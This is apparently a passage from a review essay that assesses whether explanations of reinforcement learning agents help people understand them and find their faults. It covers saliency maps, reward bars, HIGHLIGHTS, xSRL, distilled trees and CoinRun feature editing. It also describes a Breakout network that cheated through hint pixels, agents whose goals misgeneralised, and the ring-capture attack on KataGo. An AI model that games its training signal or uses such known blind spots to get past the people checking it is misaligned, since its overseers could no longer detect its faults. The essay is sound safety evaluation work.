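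Trust is also different from appropriate reliance, which means following a policy when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If a policy is right in 90 of 100 cases, someone who always follows it is right 90 times, and trusting it more can't improve that result. To improve it, an explanation has to help them catch some of the ten mistakes without rejecting too many correct decisions. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants predict an agent's behaviour and, in a separate survey, rate the explanations on a five-point scale for satisfaction, usefulness, trust and other qualities. These ratings measure what people think of an explanation, but not whether they would override the agent when it is wrong.

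### Heatmaps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an agent that plays a simple strategy game. One was a saliency map. The other was a bar chart based on *reward decomposition*, in which the agent predicts each type of reward separately and acts on the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

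Suppose a Pac-Man agent predicts 12 points from pellets and −10 from ghosts if it goes left, and 5 and −1 if it goes right. The totals are 2 and 4, so it goes right, and the bars show that it does so because of the ghosts. The method isn't purely post-hoc, because the agent has to be trained to make the separate predictions.

Each of the 124 participants saw the maps, the bars, both or neither, and the researchers scored their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the agent chooses its actions. People who saw both scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (F = 8.369, p = 0.005). These figures imply that the explanations account for only about 12% of the variation in scores among people in those two groups.

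Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw the bars with everyone who didn't, then did the same for the maps. The bars had a significant effect. The maps had a weaker effect, which was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086) and accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The group that saw both explanations counts towards both results, so these comparisons would not show whether the maps help only in combination with the bars.

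A good mental model should help people predict what an agent will do, but heatmaps have done little to help with this. In the user study in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, participants watched a clip of *Ms. Pac-Man* and judged whether an object saliency map belonged to it. They were right in 56.5% of trials in the first half and 65.5% in the second. Guessing would give about 50% if matching and non-matching maps were equally common, so people could learn to read the maps to some extent. But the maps were no better than ordinary screenshots for predicting Pac-Man's next move.

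The same study also checked whether participants' own explanations of Pac-Man's behaviour agreed with the saliency maps. This measures whether people accepted what the map seemed to show, so a participant who agrees with a misleading map scores well for a wrong explanation.

Studies of image classifiers have found a similar gap. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped participants learn about some of the image features a network responds to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. A person can know that a feature matters without knowing how strongly the network weighs it against all the others.

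### Choosing which moments to show

People can also learn about an agent by watching it, but an episode may contain thousands of steps in which nothing interesting happens. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, makes a short video of the most important moments. It rates each state by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values and keeps clips around the highest-rated states. VIPER uses a similar measure to choose training states for a decision tree. A second version of HIGHLIGHTS also avoids clips that look too much alike.

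Amir and Amir asked people recruited online to judge the abilities of *Ms. Pac-Man* agents that differed in skill. The more varied HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped them more than clips selected by simpler methods did. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Tobias Huber, Katharina Weitz and colleagues combined summaries with saliency maps. Some participants saw HIGHLIGHTS clips and others saw clips of typical states, and half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips. The choice of clips strongly affected how well people understood the agents. Adding the maps gave mixed results, with no significant improvement in most comparisons.

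*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) repeated this design with reward bars instead of heatmaps. Participants had to work out which rewards an agent prioritized in Pac-Man and in a driving game. The bars improved their answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped only in Pac-Man, where one participant noticed that the agent "would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around". Combining the clips with the bars was no better overall than using the bars alone. The combination seemed to help in the driving game when the agent gave two rewards almost equal priority, but even then participants were right only 55% of the time (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%).

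The bars had an advantage in this test because they display the preferences participants were asked about. One participant wrote that the graph "clearly shows the preference for normal pills followed by eating power pills". The result suggests that participants understood the explanation. For these agents, the bars also reveal something about the policy, since the separate predictions add up to the values the agent acts on. But participants didn't have to predict an action in a new situation, where several preferences may conflict.

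A more serious limitation of HIGHLIGHTS for finding faults is that it uses the agent's own Q-values to decide which moments are important. If an agent has never learned that a ledge is dangerous, it may give stepping forward and stepping back nearly the same value. The ledge then gets a low importance rating, and the summary leaves out the moment a safety inspector would most want to see.

### The xSRL study

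Shefin and colleagues ran one of the larger recent studies, using their xSRL method, which summarises a policy as a graph and adds estimates of reward and risk. They divided 270 students and online participants among nine conditions, each pairing one of three explanations with one of three safety mechanisms. The explanations were the estimates for a few high-risk moments (local), a graph without the estimates (global), and xSRL's graph, which combines the two. The agent had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attack forced it to take dangerous actions. The safety mechanism protected the agent in the last part of the study.

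Participants watched the agent succeed without an attack, fail under attack, and succeed under attack with the safety mechanism. They then answered questions about what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Finally, they picked the safer of the two agents. The table shows results averaged over the three safety mechanisms.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | Picked the safer agent |
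|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective explanation. The graphs did do better than the local estimates. But xSRL's advantage over the plain graph was only 3.7 points for protected agents, which is ten answers out of 270, and there was none for unprotected agents. More people picked the safer agent with the plain graph than with xSRL. (The paper also reports 40.2% for the plain graph with one safety mechanism. The average of 73.7% would require about 67.8% there, so the lower figure is probably a misprint. Taken at face value, it would make xSRL's advantage look much larger.)

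The study had no group that saw only the videos, so we can't tell how much any of the explanations helped. The participants had already watched one agent crash and the other survive an attack, and they could pick the survivor without understanding how either agent works. Shefin and colleagues note that seeing the final outcomes directly influenced people's choice of the safer agent.

The xSRL paper's results also show that people can learn an agent's general tendencies from an explanation that usually gets its individual actions wrong. For the three protected agents, the action in xSRL's graph matched the agent's actual action only 31.7% to 34.3% of the time. Participants who saw these graphs still answered 77.4% of the questions about the agents correctly. They could do so because the questions concerned general tendencies, such as avoiding a risky area, and not particular actions. The risk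 estimates were also less accurate than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an error of less than 33.5%, but only one of the five agents in the main results meets that figure, and the others range from 43.1% to 62.8%.

Participants' confidence would have been a poor guide for operators deciding when to step in. With the local explanation of one protected agent, only 40% of participants picked the safer agent, below the 50% expected by chance, yet 52.6% of the reported confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. With the plain graph of another protected agent, 90% picked correctly, but only 44.8% of the ratings were that high.

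### Reading a tree is not predicting a network

The SILVER and ReShap studies tested whether people can use decision trees copied from networks. For the SILVER study, Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each participant received a tree copied from a *Ms. Pac-Man* network, along with the feature values for a state, and had to work out the action. After four such trials, participants rated their trust in the tree. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the network would have acted differently.

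The same is true of Qian and colleagues' study for ReShap. It had 50 participants, but it also used four trials on one *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, and accuracy again meant agreement with the tree. Both papers describe the task as a test of how well people understand and predict "the agent's actions", which is correct only if "the agent" means the tree rather than the policy it copies.

One of the questions published with ReShap can be answered correctly just by comparing numbers. In the question, feature 12 is 6,892.513, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 2 is 6,187.522. The tree from the SILVER paper first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. It is, so the participant goes left. The next tests are whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Both are true, so the answer is action 7. The participant doesn't need to have seen the game, or to know what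 the features stand for or what action 7 does.

This example also reveals a problem with the ReShap study. According to the paper, the study's four questions are based on ReShap's own tree. But the worked example for that tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with all thresholds below 21, while the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. Those values fit the earlier SILVER tree, so the questions, and perhaps the responses too, probably belong to that tree. If so, the study doesn't measure how readable ReShap's tree is.

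A person who reads a tree perfectly and trusts it completely will predict the network's action only as often as the tree matches it. The RoadRunner tree agreed with its network in 54.7% of states, so even a perfect reader who trusted it would be wrong about the network nearly half the time. Researchers could measure prediction directly by showing participants the same states, asking what the *network* will do, and comparing their answers with those of a group that has only watched it play. Neither study had such a group, so we also can't tell from the trust ratings whether the tree changed anyone's trust.

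### Finding a fault with a heatmap

Few studies test whether an explanation helps people notice something wrong with a policy. Greydanus and colleagues tested this with their Breakout networks, one of which had learned to rely on "hint pixels" that revealed the expert's next move. People without expertise in the field watched videos of this network and a normal one, first without saliency maps and then with them.

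Without the maps, 67.7% of participants thought the cheating network mainly used the ball to make its decisions. With the maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. A smaller share, 58.1%, judged the normal network's strategy more robust after seeing the maps, and several said they had changed their minds because the cheating network mostly attended to "the green dots".

This is evidence that a heatmap can expose a fault, but the conditions were favourable. The hint pixels formed a visible row, and participants compared a faulty network with a sound one and were asked to look for differences in robustness and in what each network used. A real inspector may have only one policy and no sign that anything is wrong with it. Everyone also saw the maps second, so some of the change could come from watching the videos again.

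In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly and colleagues studied whether explanations reveal a spurious cue to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers on data with a planted cue, so that they knew which models relied on it. They then tested feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and methods that find the training examples behind a prediction. All were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can highlight the background, but a person looking at it is unlikely to think of blur.

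Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. When faults are rare, such false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose that 5 in 100 policies have a hidden fault, and that a heatmap looks suspicious for 80% of the faulty policies and 30% of the sound ones. An inspector would flag 4 faulty policies and about 28 sound ones, so only about one warning in eight would be right. Adebayo and colleagues tested classifiers, so their results don't give the error rates for control policies, but control doesn't make invisible cues any easier to see.

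### Predicting failures in CoinRun

Experts with better tools can do more. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent must get past saws, pits and moving enemies to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a newly generated level. The researchers grouped the channels of one layer into a few features and labelled each feature, for example as coins, saws or enemies moving left, by looking at the images that activated it most. They then used gradients to calculate how much each feature contributed to the network's value estimate and its choice of action.

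This let researchers step through failed episodes and see what the network was responding to. In some cases a feature activated even though the object it usually detects wasn't there, and the value estimate changed accordingly.

They tested their labels by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. If the labels were right, an agent without the saw feature should run into saws but still avoid enemies. In thousands of new levels, failures caused by the corresponding hazard rose many times over, while most other failures stayed about as rare as before. The edited agents still completed most levels, perhaps because they could detect the hazards in other ways or often cleared them by luck.

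This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because Hilton and colleagues knew in advance which failures should increase. But they had created the faults themselves, and the people using the tool had also built it. The experiment shows that knowing a network's features can help experts predict the effect of damaging it, but not how often that knowledge would lead an inspector to an existing weakness.

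In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put it elsewhere. The agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. Finding a feature that detects coins and raises the value estimate would not show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or treating it as a sign that the end was near. Moving the coin distinguishes these explanations without access to the network's activations.

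### KataGo's blind spot

Researchers found the best-known hidden fault in a game-playing program without any explanation of its network. The program was KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with search, as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked it by training a second network to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, with a reward only for winning. During training, the attacker's search could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but nobody had to understand how that network chose them.

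The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. The attacker's main strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then gradually surround the ring from outside. KataGo still estimates a high chance of winning until it is too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures the whole ring at once.

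A summary built from the moments that KataGo rates as critical would probably miss the early part of this attack, because KataGo's evaluations don't yet reflect the danger. But people could learn the attack from the attacker's games, and a strong amateur on the research team used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer. For predicting and exploiting KataGo's mistake, a handful of games it had lost was a better explanation than any of the heatmaps or trees above.

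KataGo's behaviour shows that it misjudges groups that form a ring, but the cause has been harder to explain. One hypothesis is that the network, which is convolutional and passes information between neighbouring points, judges whether a long group is safe by adding up information along the chain of stones. In a ring the chain has no end, so the network could count the same empty points more than once. This is plausible, but confirming it would require finding the computation in the network and changing it, as researchers did with parts of the Sokoban network.

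Attempts to fix the weakness provide indirect evidence about its cause. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions that contain rings, repeatedly training against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring attack. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, convolution can't be the whole explanation. The failure of the other two defences suggests that the networks learned to handle the rings they had seen but not to judge rings in general.

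Interpretability methods may still be able to find such faults. Wang and colleagues didn't search with them for comparison, and an attacker has a clear score to work with, since every game ends in a win or a loss. Many faults in robots or cars have no equally simple test. The case does show that a policy can play at a superhuman level for years with a weakness that people can learn to exploit, and that describing a fault accurately isn't enough to repair it. The Sokoban researchers, by contrast, could extend their network's plans to larger boards because they knew what was fading inside it.

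A fair comparison would give two teams the same policy, with a planted fault that neither knows about, and the same time and computing power. One team could analyse the network's internals, while the other could only play against the policy or train attackers against it. Counting the faults each team found, and its false alarms, would measure how well each approach finds faults, which most user studies leave out.
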